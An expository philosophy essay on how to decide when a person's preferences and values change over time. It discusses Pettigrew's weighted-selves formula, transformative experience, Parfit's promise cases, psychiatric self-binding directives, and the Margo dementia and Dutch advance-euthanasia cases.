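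Tyler Cowen defended the impulsive side of a person in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* (1991). He objected that writers on self-control usually assume that the self who makes rules should prevail. A miser who can never bring himself to spend, or a worker who always puts off a holiday, may need help to escape their own rules. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Kivetz and Keinan (2006) found evidence that people come to regret this kind of restraint. The more time had passed since people chose work over pleasure, the more they regretted it, because their guilt about indulgence faded while their sense of having missed out grew.

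Regret does not determine which preference counts either, because a person also feels it at a particular time. At 65, the woman might be glad of her year abroad because she has forgotten how worried she was about money at 50. But these objections refute the assumption that favoring restraint is always safe when a person's preferences conflict.

The pension table shows a further difficulty with the long-run criterion. At a steady rate of 5%, the woman plans to take the money and then takes it. Her plan and her choice both meet the criterion, because it corrects *β* and leaves *δ* as it is. Sidgwick would object to both if the steady rate reflects only indifference to later years. She can neglect her old age even when a constant discount rate keeps her preferences from reversing.

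### Rules that take no side

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid judging which self is right. They propose to call one option better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when she could have the first. Where her choices conflict, the rule leaves the options unranked, as with 100 today and 130 tomorrow in the earlier example. If the later reward were 170, she would wait for it even on the day, since 0.6 × 170 is 102, and the rule would rank waiting as better. It would likewise rank leaving the pension alone as better at a steady rate of 2% and taking the money as better at 5%, but would leave the two unranked at 3%.

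Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to disregard a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If the woman thought that her pension would grow by 1% a year when it would really grow by 4%, her decision to withdraw it would not count. But choosing differently five years earlier is not in itself evidence that she misunderstood. This makes the rule cautious, but it also means that the more someone's choices conflict, the less the rule lets economists conclude about what is good for her.

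Robert Sugden doubts that there is a true preference for a better rule to find. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. These economists assume that removing the errors would reveal the person's true, consistent preferences. The three writers think psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent. Hunger and the nearness of an option affect how people choose, but so does everything else about how human minds work, and removing all of these influences may leave no preference at all.

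Sugden instead values people's opportunities to get what they want at the time they want it. On this view, the woman's plan at 25 and her withdrawal at 30 are both her own choices. Each is valid when she makes it, and she doesn't have to show that they are consistent.

This is an attractive account of her authority, since it lets her decide at each age without having to prove that she has decided well, but it is less satisfactory as an account of her interests. If the numbers in the example measure well-being, she can be worse off for taking 100 instead of 130, even if she had no hidden preference for waiting. A defender of the long-run criterion can therefore accept Sugden's criticism and say that he was never looking for an inner agent. But he then has to argue, as Sidgwick did, that the timing of a benefit makes no difference to its worth. He cannot infer this from her choices, which are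 inconsistent on the point.

### The same wants throughout

The man Strotz describes drops yesterday's plan because he is judging it from a later date, "not because his tastes have changed in any unexpected way". The woman in the example uses the same formula every day, with the same *β* and *δ*. She likes 130 units better than 100 and dislikes waiting, both when she plans to take the 130 and when she takes the 100. A preference reversal can therefore occur even when what a person wants stays exactly the same.

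In *value change*, by contrast, what a person cares about for its own sake changes. Suppose that at 25 the woman cared most about security, and by 30 she cares more about seeing the world. Her behavior looks the same in both cases, since she resolves to keep her pension and then withdraws it. One way to tell the cases apart is to put the choice in the future again. If at 30 she would still refuse to release the money for a trip at 35, the nearness of this year's trip probably explains her withdrawal. If she would release it for that trip too, her values have probably changed.

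In practice, impatience is not always easy to separate from a change in values. A woman who goes abroad on impulse at 30 may come home at 31 with different values and endorse the trip that her plan at 25 ruled out. An economist could correct for her impatience by setting her *β* to 1, but would still need to know whether to judge the year abroad by what she cared about before she went or by what she cares about now.

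## Whose values should decide when values will change?

The woman has to decide about her year abroad before she goes, when she can only predict what she will care about afterwards. Under standard theories of rational choice, a person should combine what she believes with what she values, which assumes that she has a single set of values. Bricker (1980) pointed out in *Prudence* that people's conceptions of what is good change throughout their lives, and that a person's conception at one time may conflict radically with her conception at another.

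Sometimes the choice itself changes a person's values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes struggling for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He would dislike having less time for his friends, but he had watched some of them become parents and begin to value time with a child more. His summary of the book for Open for Debate, also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), adds the example of emigration, since research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country.

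Suppose the woman of 30 is also deciding whether to have a child. She currently prefers not to, but expects that if she had one, she would come to value being a parent very highly.

### Experiences nobody can judge in advance

The American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person cannot know what it is like until she has had it. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit is usually only epistemically transformative, but Paul thinks having a first child can be both.

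Each part creates its own problem. If the woman cannot imagine what being a parent would be like for her, she cannot work out how much she would value it. Even if someone could tell her, she would not know whether to go by that later value or by the value she places on parenthood now. Paul suggests that she could instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life is like, including who she would become.

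Pettigrew thinks the first problem is manageable. The woman can treat her later values as uncertain and estimate how likely each possibility is from what has happened to other people. Paul objects that she would then be relying on facts about strangers for a decision that ought to express her own point of view. Sarah Moss objects that a person needs to know these probabilities, and may not. Pettigrew replies that Moss sets the standard too high, which seems right, since patients often have to choose treatments on evidence from other patients. But better evidence would not solve the second problem, because a woman who knew exactly how her values would change would still have to decide which of them to use.

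### Values a person has given up

If values a person does not yet have can matter, perhaps values she no longer has can matter too. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit recalled that what he most wanted when he was young was to be a poet. This desire was not *conditional on its own persistence*, meaning that he wanted to be a poet whether or not he would still want it later. Most people would say he had no reason to write poems once the desire had gone. But someone who counts the desires she will have at 65, on the grounds that it makes no difference when she has a desire, seems to have to count the ones she had at 15 as well.

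Many desires cause no difficulty because they are conditional. A girl who wants a pony for her next birthday probably wants one only if she will still like ponies. Ideals don't depend on future desires in this way. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, notes that someone who wants to be honest in future wants this even if she later stops caring about honesty. But a person who gives up an ideal often thinks it was a mistake, which gives her a reason to ignore it that she would lack if the desire had simply faded.

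Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. A possible counterexample is a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. If only his present values count, he should call one, and many people find that hard to accept. Pettigrew denies that the man's values have changed. He thinks the man is still an atheist at heart and that fear is tempting him to act against his values. Pettigrew contrasts him with a woman who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. If she asks for a priest, few people would say that her years of atheism count against calling one.

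Pettigrew's own argument for counting past values appeals to sacrifice. In one example, a student called Roshni is undecided about going to university. Her late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped that she would go. Roshni could reasonably let this tip the balance, and Pettigrew thinks she is obliged to give it some weight. In another, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician but has recently lost all interest in music. The hours she spent studying instead of seeing her friends have won her a place to study physics. Pettigrew thinks she should likewise give some weight to what her past selves wanted, because of their sacrifices.

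The two cases differ because Roshni's grandmother kept her hopes until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's past selves also kept its values for as long as it existed, but this will persuade only those who already think of a person as a series of selves. His definition of sacrifice creates another difficulty. He says that an act is not a sacrifice if the person expects something in return, so that people cannot place others under an obligation by doing them favours. But most people who practise an instrument or save for retirement expect to enjoy the results themselves. By this definition they have made investments rather than sacrifices, so their later selves owe them nothing. Pettigrew has to suppose that the young Blandine worked only so that she could choose freely later, but few teenagers who want to be in a band probably have that motive.

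### A person as a group

Pettigrew treats the question of whose values to use as a problem of collective choice. He compares a person to a university, which lasts for centuries while its members come and go. The present self acts as chief executive until her successor takes over. In that role she has to decide on behalf of all the members, so she needs a way to combine their values.

Pettigrew thinks a person making a decision does not need to combine the beliefs of her past, present and future selves. If she uses her present beliefs, and has taken account of all her evidence, her other selves have no complaint, because they all want to be right about the same world. They would have a complaint if she used only her present values. Pettigrew rejects the view that one set of values is correct and that she should use it, because he thinks this requires an implausibly strong belief in objective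 value. He also does not let the later self decide alone, even though she will live with the result, because a person could then justify adopting whatever values were easiest to satisfy.

He proposes that the woman should choose the option *a* with the highest value on this formula:

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*ₐ(*s*) × [*α*₁*U*₁(*s*) + *α*₂*U*₂(*s*) + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ(*s*)]

Here *s* is a way her life might go, and *P*ₐ(*s*) is how likely she now thinks it is if she chooses *a*. *U*₁(*s*), *U*₂(*s*) and so on are the values, or *utilities*, that her selves at different times in that life would give to it. The weights, *α*₁, *α*₂ and so on, add up to 1 and can differ between possible lives. Her description of each life must include everything that any of her selves would care about, because otherwise the result can depend on how she describes it.

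In an example with invented numbers, the woman has only a present self and a later self, and she is certain how her values will develop. Her present self values staying childless at 8 and having a child at 5. Her later self would value her own life at 6 if she had stayed childless and at 10 if she had become a parent. If the present self has weight *w* and the later self has weight 1 − *w*, staying childless is worth 8*w* + 6(1 − *w*), and having a child is worth 5*w* + 10(1 − *w*).

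| Present self's weight | Staying childless | Having a child | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | Have a child |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 8.5 | Have a child |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | Have a child |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 7.0 | Stay childless |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 6.0 | Stay childless |
| 1 | 8.0 | 5.0 | Stay childless |

The two options are equal when *w* is 4/7, or about 0.57. If she gives her present self more weight than that, she should stay childless.

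Now suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that parenthood would leave her values as they are, so that she would still value it at only 5. The average value her later self would place on parenthood then falls from 10 to 8, and she should stay childless if she gives her present self a weight of more than 0.4.

### Do a 10 and an 8 measure the same thing?

The calculation assumes that both selves measure value on the same scale. Economists can measure how strongly one person wants something by the risks she would take to get it. If she is indifferent between an outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst outcome she can think of, its value lies halfway between theirs. But the numbers assigned to the best and worst outcomes are arbitrary, so economists can't use this method to compare one self's scale with another's.

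This matters more for changing selves than for an ordinary group. If a committee member adds 3 to all her scores, every option gains equally and the ranking stays the same. But the mother in the example will exist only if the woman has a child, so adding 3 to the mother's scores raises the value of having a child but not of staying childless. This moves the threshold from 0.57 to 0.7.

One might stipulate that everyone's worst outcome counts as 0 and everyone's best as 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the value of his lemon ice cream just by imagining more horrible tortures. In another method, due to the economist John Harsanyi, the chooser imagines being each of the people concerned and compares how good their situations would be for them. If Paul is right about transformative experience, the woman cannot do this for herself as a mother.

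Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences in value. Suppose the woman now values parenthood at 5 if her friends live nearby and at 0 if they don't. If becoming a mother would raise the value she gives to parenthood with friends nearby by as much as having them nearby adds now, her later self values it at 10. A second comparison of this kind fixes the rest of the scale. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask people to make these comparisons. A mother looking back could perhaps make one, but the woman has to do it before she has a child, when she can only guess how much her feelings will grow.

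### What should fix the weights?

Pettigrew shows that giving past, present and future selves equal weight, though it looks fair, can make giving in to oppression too attractive. Suppose a woman can either campaign against oppression in her society or learn to approve of it. Campaigning would bring a modest improvement, which her past, present and future selves would each value at 4, for a total of 12. If she learns to approve, her past and present selves value the unreformed society at 2 each, but her future self values it at 9. The total is then 13, so with equal weights she should learn to approve.

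Pettigrew suggests that a person making a decision could give no weight to any of her selves whose values are morally impermissible. He also suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from her present ones. We tend to accuse people of selling out when they drop their values for easier ones, and he thinks the accusation grows stronger with the size of the change. Like Parfit, he thinks people can reasonably care less about selves with whom they share fewer memories and beliefs.

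In the parenthood example, the woman might give her later self a weight of 0.5 if she stays childless, but only 0.3 if she becomes a mother, because motherhood would change her values more. Staying childless is then worth 7, and having a child is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5. With a weight of 0.5 in both cases, having the child would be the better choice. This way of setting weights protects people from selling out, but it also counts against any option that would change them, even for the better.

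Weights that favour a person's present self also shift as she gets older and a later self becomes the present one. Her preferences can then reverse, and a trader like Ahmed's could exploit her. Fixed, equal weights would prevent this. Pettigrew replies that someone can be exploitable without being irrational, and that a person who had to weigh all her selves equally might feel alienated from her own decisions.

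Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance, because almost any choice can have the highest value if the person picks suitable weights for their different selves. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension payments to charity, but expects that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money, since his retired self's values differ greatly from his present ones. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to become charitable later. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should commit her money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable for her to give her later self more weight because that self's values are morally better.

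Pettigrew accepts that rationality leaves the weights largely open. He offers considerations to reflect on when setting them, and describes the few actual requirements as closer to moral ones. Burri allows that decision theory may be unable to do much better. But this leaves the present self with more authority than the comparison with a chief executive suggests, since she also decides how much weight each of her other selves gets.

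### Which attitudes show how well a life goes?

Bykvist asks which life would better serve a person's interests. In one of his examples, a woman's preferences give no stable answer because she knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single.

Preferences can mislead even when they would be the same whichever option a person chose. In Pettigrew's example, one pill makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes her hate sorbet and hate chocolate slightly less. She can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate. Whichever she picks, she will prefer chocolate, yet she should obviously take the first pill and eat a dessert she loves. Bykvist shows that a theory of well-being contradicts itself in cases like this if it includes both the claim that a life is good for someone when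 she likes it and the claim that one life is better for her than another when she would prefer it whichever she led. He gives up the second claim and holds that what matters is how a person feels about the life she actually leads, not how she would have felt about a life she never had.

Pettigrew's formula is consistent with this, since it ignores what the mother would think of the childless life she did not lead. But it also includes the present self's low opinion of parenthood. Moreno (2025) explains in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* that Bykvist later argued that a person's well-being during a period depends only on her attitude to that period while living through it. By this standard, the woman's opinion at 30 has no effect on how well off she is as a mother.

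Moreno objects that an attitude to another time can mean two different things. Someone who loves grapes now but will dislike them in old age probably doesn't mind whether she eats them then. Her present liking shows only that she would enjoy some now. But if a young woman does mind what her older self will do, Moreno sees no reason to ignore this when asking how well off the young woman is.

The present self's 5 for parenthood is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean only that she would not enjoy looking after a child this year, which has little bearing on a life in which she will enjoy it. Or it may reflect an ideal of life that leaves no room for children, in which case she objects now to what her later self would become. She could then agree with Bykvist that she would be better off during her years as a mother and still give her present ideal some weight in deciding.

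### "I'll be glad I did it"

Elizabeth Harman warned in 2009 against treating the prediction that someone will be glad of a choice as a justification for making it. Parents often offer this prediction to people who are undecided about having a child. One of Harman's examples is a young woman deciding whether to become pregnant. If she does, she will love the child and be glad she had it, but that does not show that she should have it now. Her gladness will be reasonable because she loves that particular child, and she would have loved a child born later just as much. People tend to become attached to whatever has shaped their lives, so they may endorse either choice once they have made it.

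Pettigrew gives a starker case. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around 40. The danger will have passed in three months. If she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, but she should obviously wait.

Harman thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice can be a good reason to make it in other cases, such as going for a run. Pettigrew thinks this reasoning is always a mistake, because it ignores what the person values when she decides and makes the wrong comparison. In the parenthood example, the mother who is glad is comparing her life with the childless life she might have had, judging both by her values as a mother. The formula instead compares the 10 she gives her own life with the 6 that a childless later self would give the childless life.

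This identifies an error in the reasoning, but it does not fully answer Harman's worry. The mother's 10 may be high because people become attached to whatever life they have. None of Pettigrew's suggestions for setting the weights distinguishes values a person acquires through experience from values someone has instilled in her, if both are equally far from her current values. Pettigrew discusses a similar concern, raised by Paul and Cass Sunstein, that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he considers what such changes mean for autonomy.

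### Reaching for new values

Some people want their values to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more about fun. He expects spending time with a more light-hearted friend would change him. If he gave less weight to selves whose values differ from his current ones, he would give less weight to the self he hopes to become. His wish is a higher-order value, meaning a value about values. Strohmaier (2021), in a review also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that Pettigrew gives such values too little space.

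The philosopher Agnes Callard puts wishes like Giang's at the centre of her book *Aspiration* (2018). She calls someone an aspirant if she is working to acquire a value that she can so far only partly appreciate. Her example is a student who takes a music class to learn to love classical music. The student does not love it yet, so that love cannot be her reason. She is not there only for a good grade either, because the grade alone would not satisfy her. Callard says the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. The student may promise herself a treat for listening to a whole symphony, knowing that the treat is only a substitute for a better reason she hopes to have later.

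Callard thinks people often do not face a single choice between old values and new ones. Before becoming a parent, for example, someone may gradually come to care about parenthood over years of looking after friends' children and imagining a family. On Callard's view, such a person judges her efforts by the standards of the person she is trying to become, because she regards her present understanding as incomplete. Her later self therefore has some authority over her present self, and she acknowledges that authority.

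Callard's account describes many changes of value better than a table of utilities does, since the present self already partly shares the later self's values. But an aspirant may be wrong about what she aspires to. A student who works for years to love opera might end up with only the habit of going. The account also does not apply to changes that people expect but do not seek, such as Fernando's loss of interest in charity.

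It does suggest an answer to Burri's question about Fernanda. If Fernanda merely predicts that she will become charitable, as she might predict needing glasses, the values she will have in retirement are those of someone she happens to be turning into. But if she is trying to become more generous, she already has a reason of her own not to commit the money to portraits.

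## Can an earlier decision bind a later self?

A person who expects to lose her current values can ask someone else to hold her to them. If her values do change, the helper must choose between her earlier instruction and a later wish that contradicts it.

### The Russian's promise

Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

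Someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit thinks most people believe this whatever the promise is about, as long as the recipient is of sound mind. The husband is of sound mind, so he can release his wife unless she made the promise to a different person. Parfit thinks she might understandably see it that way, feeling that she has obligations to two different people and that doing what her husband now asks would betray the young man she married. That young man can never release her, because he would want to only after losing his ideals. Parfit compares her position to that of someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children.

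Parfit claims only that reductionism makes this way of thinking more plausible. But if the older man counts as someone else, the estates will belong to him, so the young man has signed away another person's property, and a promise to help with that would not normally bind anyone. The young man could avoid this problem by giving the land away on the day he inherits it, but he needs the promise only in case he has lost his ideals by then. Parfit also suggests that a promise may bind its maker less as she becomes less connected with the self who made it, so the wife's promise keeps its full force only if she has changed much less than her husband.

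In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard objects that the young man treats his future values as something to predict and guard against, when he could decide to keep them. This is a fair criticism of a man who gives up on himself too easily, but someone can resolve to keep his ideals and still know that wealth changes most people.

Much of the story's appeal may come from sympathy with the peasants. Suppose instead that a young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give away his estates, then becomes a socialist in middle age. Few people would think she had to stop him from giving them away, although her promise is just as serious and he has changed just as much. If the wife in the original story should refuse her husband, the reason is probably that the peasants ought to have the land, which would be a reason even if she had promised nothing.

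### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore any plea to untie him. When he hears the song, he begs to be released, but they keep rowing.

Parfit agrees that the crew should ignore Ulysses, but sees no need to describe him as two people. Extraordinary temptation clouds a person's judgement, as addiction does, so a plea made in either state does not release anyone from a promise. For example, a friend who has promised to refuse a smoker cigarettes is still bound by that promise when the smoker begs for them.

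Ulysses engages in *self-binding*, which means arranging now for others to restrict or overrule one's later wishes. Its defenders usually set three conditions for honouring such an arrangement. The earlier judgement must be settled, in that the person understood what she was asking for and nobody pressed her into it. She must have foreseen a particular kind of lapse and expected it to pass, so that she can judge afterwards whether the others acted rightly. She must also be able to revoke the arrangement while her judgement is sound, so that she is not stuck with an instruction she has come to reject. The arrangement would be useless, however, if she could also revoke it during the lapse.

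The Russian meets only the condition about settled judgement, because his change of heart is not a lapse, he does not expect it to pass, and he has tried to make the arrangement irrevocable. The conditions matter more for arrangements that allow others to use force than for commercial commitment devices, such as locked savings accounts.

### Directives for a psychiatric crisis

During a manic episode, a person with bipolar disorder may spend recklessly and refuse treatment, then regret both after recovering. A *self-binding directive* lets her consent in advance to compulsory treatment in a later episode. In a release from Ruhr University Bochum (2023), the ethicist Matthé Scholten explains that without one, doctors can normally compel treatment only when there is a risk of significant harm to health, and that social and financial damage often happens before then.

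The Netherlands has recognised these directives since 2008 and adopted new rules in 2020. According to Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, the new law treats restoring a patient's autonomy as one purpose of compulsory care, alongside preventing harm. The *Memorie van toelichting* on internetconsultatie.nl, which explains a draft bill amending the law, describes how a directive works. The person must have *capacity* when she writes it, meaning she can understand and weigh the decision. She specifies the circumstances in which it applies, the kinds of treatment and how long they may last, and can later change or withdraw it. If the circumstances arise and she resists, the directive should normally prevail as long as she can no longer reasonably assess her own interests. A judge must still authorise the treatment.

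This fits the three conditions well, but a directive is most useful at the start of an episode, when the person may still have capacity. Nauta and Meynen explain that Dutch doctors must respect a competent patient's wishes unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others. Some writers would let a directive override even a competent refusal, on the grounds that it expresses the person's long-term values. That would prevent more damage, but it would mean using force against someone who understands the decision and has changed her mind.

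It is also unclear how much earlier a directive lets Dutch doctors act. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), a psychiatrist describes a patient whose directive was meant to allow treatment before he met the usual legal threshold of serious harm. Ministers sent the draft bill out for advice in May 2025, according to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Advies van de president van de Hoge Raad en de procureur-generaal*. Under the bill, however, the clinician would also have to check that the usual criteria were met. The directive would speed up the procedure, with a judge ruling within three working days, but it would not lower the threshold, so some of the damage Scholten describes would still happen before doctors could act.

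Many people who might need such a directive like the idea. A British charity surveyed its mailing list in 2017, and 932 people with bipolar disorder completed the survey. The survey asked whether a person's advance care plan should be respected even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the reasons 565 of them gave.

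| View of self-binding | All respondents (932) | Respondents whose reasons the researchers analysed (565) |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 719 (77%) | 463 (82%) |
| Ambivalent | 120 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| Against | 90 (10%) | 65 (12%) |

Of the 463 supporters who explained their view, 411 (89%) said that illness distorted their thinking. One supporter already used such a statement to let staff detain her if necessary, and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 opponents, 33 had practical worries, such as that a plan might be out of date, and 26 thought that what they wanted when ill was still valid. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic and felt that it moved life on in important ways, so for that person a directive against mania would not be protection against a lapse.

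People who had experienced compulsory detention were not more opposed to self-binding. About 36% of supporters had been through it, compared with 25% of opponents. This is some evidence that supporters knew what they were agreeing to, but the question did not mention force and opened with the statement that some people thought self-binding a good idea. The response rate, including carers, was only 5.6%, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Support was somewhat lower, at 69%, for including a self-binding clause in respondents' own plans, as van Melle and colleagues report.

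Few people write these directives, even in the Netherlands. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had one, along with 13 professionals and a policy expert. They blamed the low numbers partly on professionals not knowing about directives and partly on a lack of help with writing them. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy. Some directives may make force unnecessary by reminding people what they wanted when they were well. But the researchers found these patients through their clinicians, so people who had bad experiences may be missing. In Britain, *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* cites two surveys in which only 11% and 17% of people with bipolar disorder had made a formal advance request for treatment, and 10% and 6% had made an advance refusal.

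### Margo

Dementia raises a harder problem, because the patient will not recover and judge what others did for her. The best-known case is that of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease described by Andrew Firlik, who met her as a medical student. She skipped around in the mystery novels she read, painted much the same picture every day, and was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that years earlier, when her mind was clear, Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

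Dworkin thinks that giving Margo the antibiotics would violate her autonomy. One reason to let people run their own lives is that they usually know best what is good for them. That reason would give the directive little weight, because when Margo signed it she knew less about her present life than her nurse does now. Dworkin prefers a different reason, that people should be able to shape their lives according to their own values. Margo can no longer do this, so her earlier decision still stands.

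Dworkin makes a similar argument about Margo's interests. *Experiential interests* are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying food or painting. *Critical interests* are interests in what makes a life a success by the person's own considered standards, such as being a good parent or staying independent. Dworkin thinks critical interests last even when a person has forgotten them. If Margo believed that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made, keeping her alive may be bad for her, however pleasant her days are. He allows that there may be other reasons to treat her, since it might seem unforgivable to let such a contented woman die.

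In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that Margo may no longer be the person who signed. If too few psychological links remain for them to be the same person, following the directive would mean letting one person die on another's instructions. Most theories of identity would not so readily count Margo as a new person. Animalists would call her the same individual throughout, and so would Parfit as long as her psychological continuity is unbroken, as it may be for much of a slow decline. Anyone who calls her a new person also has to say that the first woman has died, even though her marriage has not ended.

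Dresser's other objections do not depend on identity. Many people never form a view of their lives as a whole, and care more about how life feels than Dworkin supposes. People may also sign directives with a poor understanding of dementia, expecting to be miserable when they will in fact be content. A competent patient who refuses treatment can change her mind once she sees what her illness is like, but Margo's directive takes effect only when she can no longer reconsider it. This is a serious weakness in any directive about a state its author has never been in.

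In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska takes a middle position, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can still *value* things even though they can no longer survey their lives as a whole. Someone who values a thing, rather than just wanting it, thinks she would be making a mistake if she stopped caring about it, and her sense of her own worth may depend on it. One of her examples is a patient known as Dr B, who took pride in helping with a research project and looked down on the games at his day centre. Such patients may need help to act on their values, but Jaworska thinks others should respect those values even if they conflict with earlier ones. Her argument leaves room for Dworkin's view when a patient can no longer value anything.

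Under this test, doctors would need to know whether Margo values her painting or merely enjoys it. That is a better question than whether she can still plan her life, though it may be hard to answer for someone who can barely explain herself. The test also does not explain why the enjoyment of someone who has stopped valuing things should count for so little.

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan argues that each of us is a mind, and lasts as long as enough of the same brain can support consciousness. On this view, Margo is the woman who signed. But he thinks the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on both the size of the benefit and how closely she is psychologically connected to her future self who receives it. He calls this a *time-relative interest*. In one example, a 20-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment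 would give her a long and happy life, but would wipe out her memories and transform her character. McMahan expects many people would refuse it, even though the same individual would enjoy the long life.

To apply this to Margo with invented numbers, suppose she would have 10 units of enjoyment in each of the next five years, and that her connection with her present self halves every year. Her present interest in those years is then 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.6 + 0.3, or about 10 units. For a healthy woman who lost 5% of her connections a year, it would be about 43. On this measure, death from pneumonia would be a much smaller loss for Margo than for the healthy woman.

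But weak connections also count against her directive, because the younger woman had little psychological connection with the self who would live with dementia. By the same formula, she had only a weak interest in sparing that self discomfort or boredom. Her directive has more force if it expresses a critical interest in what her whole life amounts to, but the formula gives no way to weigh that interest against Margo's enjoyment. McMahan's account explains why Margo's death might matter less than another woman's, but Margo's contentment still counts in favour of the antibiotics.

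### An advance request for euthanasia

In 2016, a Dutch doctor euthanized a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had requested euthanasia in writing. She had written that she did not want to live in a nursing home and wanted to die when she felt the time was right (DutchNews.nl, 2020). By the time she entered a nursing home, she no longer had capacity. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee. When she sat up and seemed to draw back during the procedure, her son-in-law pushed her back down. A district court acquitted the doctor (Associated Press, 2020). Newser's *Dutch Court Clears Way for Euthanasia in Dementia Cases* adds that prosecutors had pointed to signs that she might have changed her mind.

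In April 2020, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld that decision and set out when doctors may act on such a request. The patient must have specifically asked for euthanasia in the event that advanced dementia left her unable to express her will. Doctors may interpret her words in light of other evidence about what she intended. She must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and two independent doctors should normally advise. Even then, doctors may have to refuse if her behaviour shows that her condition is not the one she described. The court also set aside a disciplinary warning against the doctor, but its rulings had no legal effect for the people involved (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, 2020).

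The ruling gives an advance request less authority than Dworkin's argument might suggest. The request makes euthanasia possible only if the patient is also suffering now, so a Dutch doctor could not give euthanasia to someone as happy as Margo. A patient's behaviour can be difficult to interpret. The court accepted that doctors might sedate a patient beforehand because she could act unpredictably, but sedation also makes it harder for her to show that she does not want to die. It is therefore very important that doctors look for such signs in the preceding weeks. These cases are rare. Newser reports fewer than 20 between 2002, when euthanasia became legal, and the doctor's trial in 2019.

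Refusing treatment in advance is legally different from asking to die. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a valid advance refusal binding, whether or not the patient is suffering. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. An advance refusal is not valid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. A court might have to decide whether Margo's evident pleasure in her life counted as inconsistent with her refusal.

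### Telling the cases apart

Suppose the woman in the pension case gave her brother the pension papers when she was 25 and told him not to return them before she retired, whatever she said. At 30, she asks for them back so that she can go abroad. This case is only partly similar to the others.

| Person | Has capacity when the instruction applies? | Lapse or change of values? | Can the result of following the instruction be undone? | Who lives with the result? |
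|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | No | Lapse | Yes, the crew can untie him | Ulysses, who is soon himself again |
| Someone in a manic episode | Perhaps at first, often not later | Usually a lapse | Partly, since she can leave hospital but may remember the force | The same person after recovery |
| The Russian | Yes | Change of values | Not once the peasants own the land | The older man and the peasants |
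| Margo | No, and she will not regain it | Loss of the ability to judge by her old values | No, if she dies | Margo |
| The woman of 30 | Yes | Could be either | Yes, she can withdraw the money later | The woman at 30 and at 65 |

The answer depends most on the later self's capacity. If she can understand and weigh the decision, she can normally cancel an instruction that concerns only her own life, because she is now the one in a position to decide about it. Even Dworkin accepts this. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and asked doctors to hold him to it, but who pleads for blood when he is about to die. Dworkin thinks the doctors should honor that plea if the man is competent.

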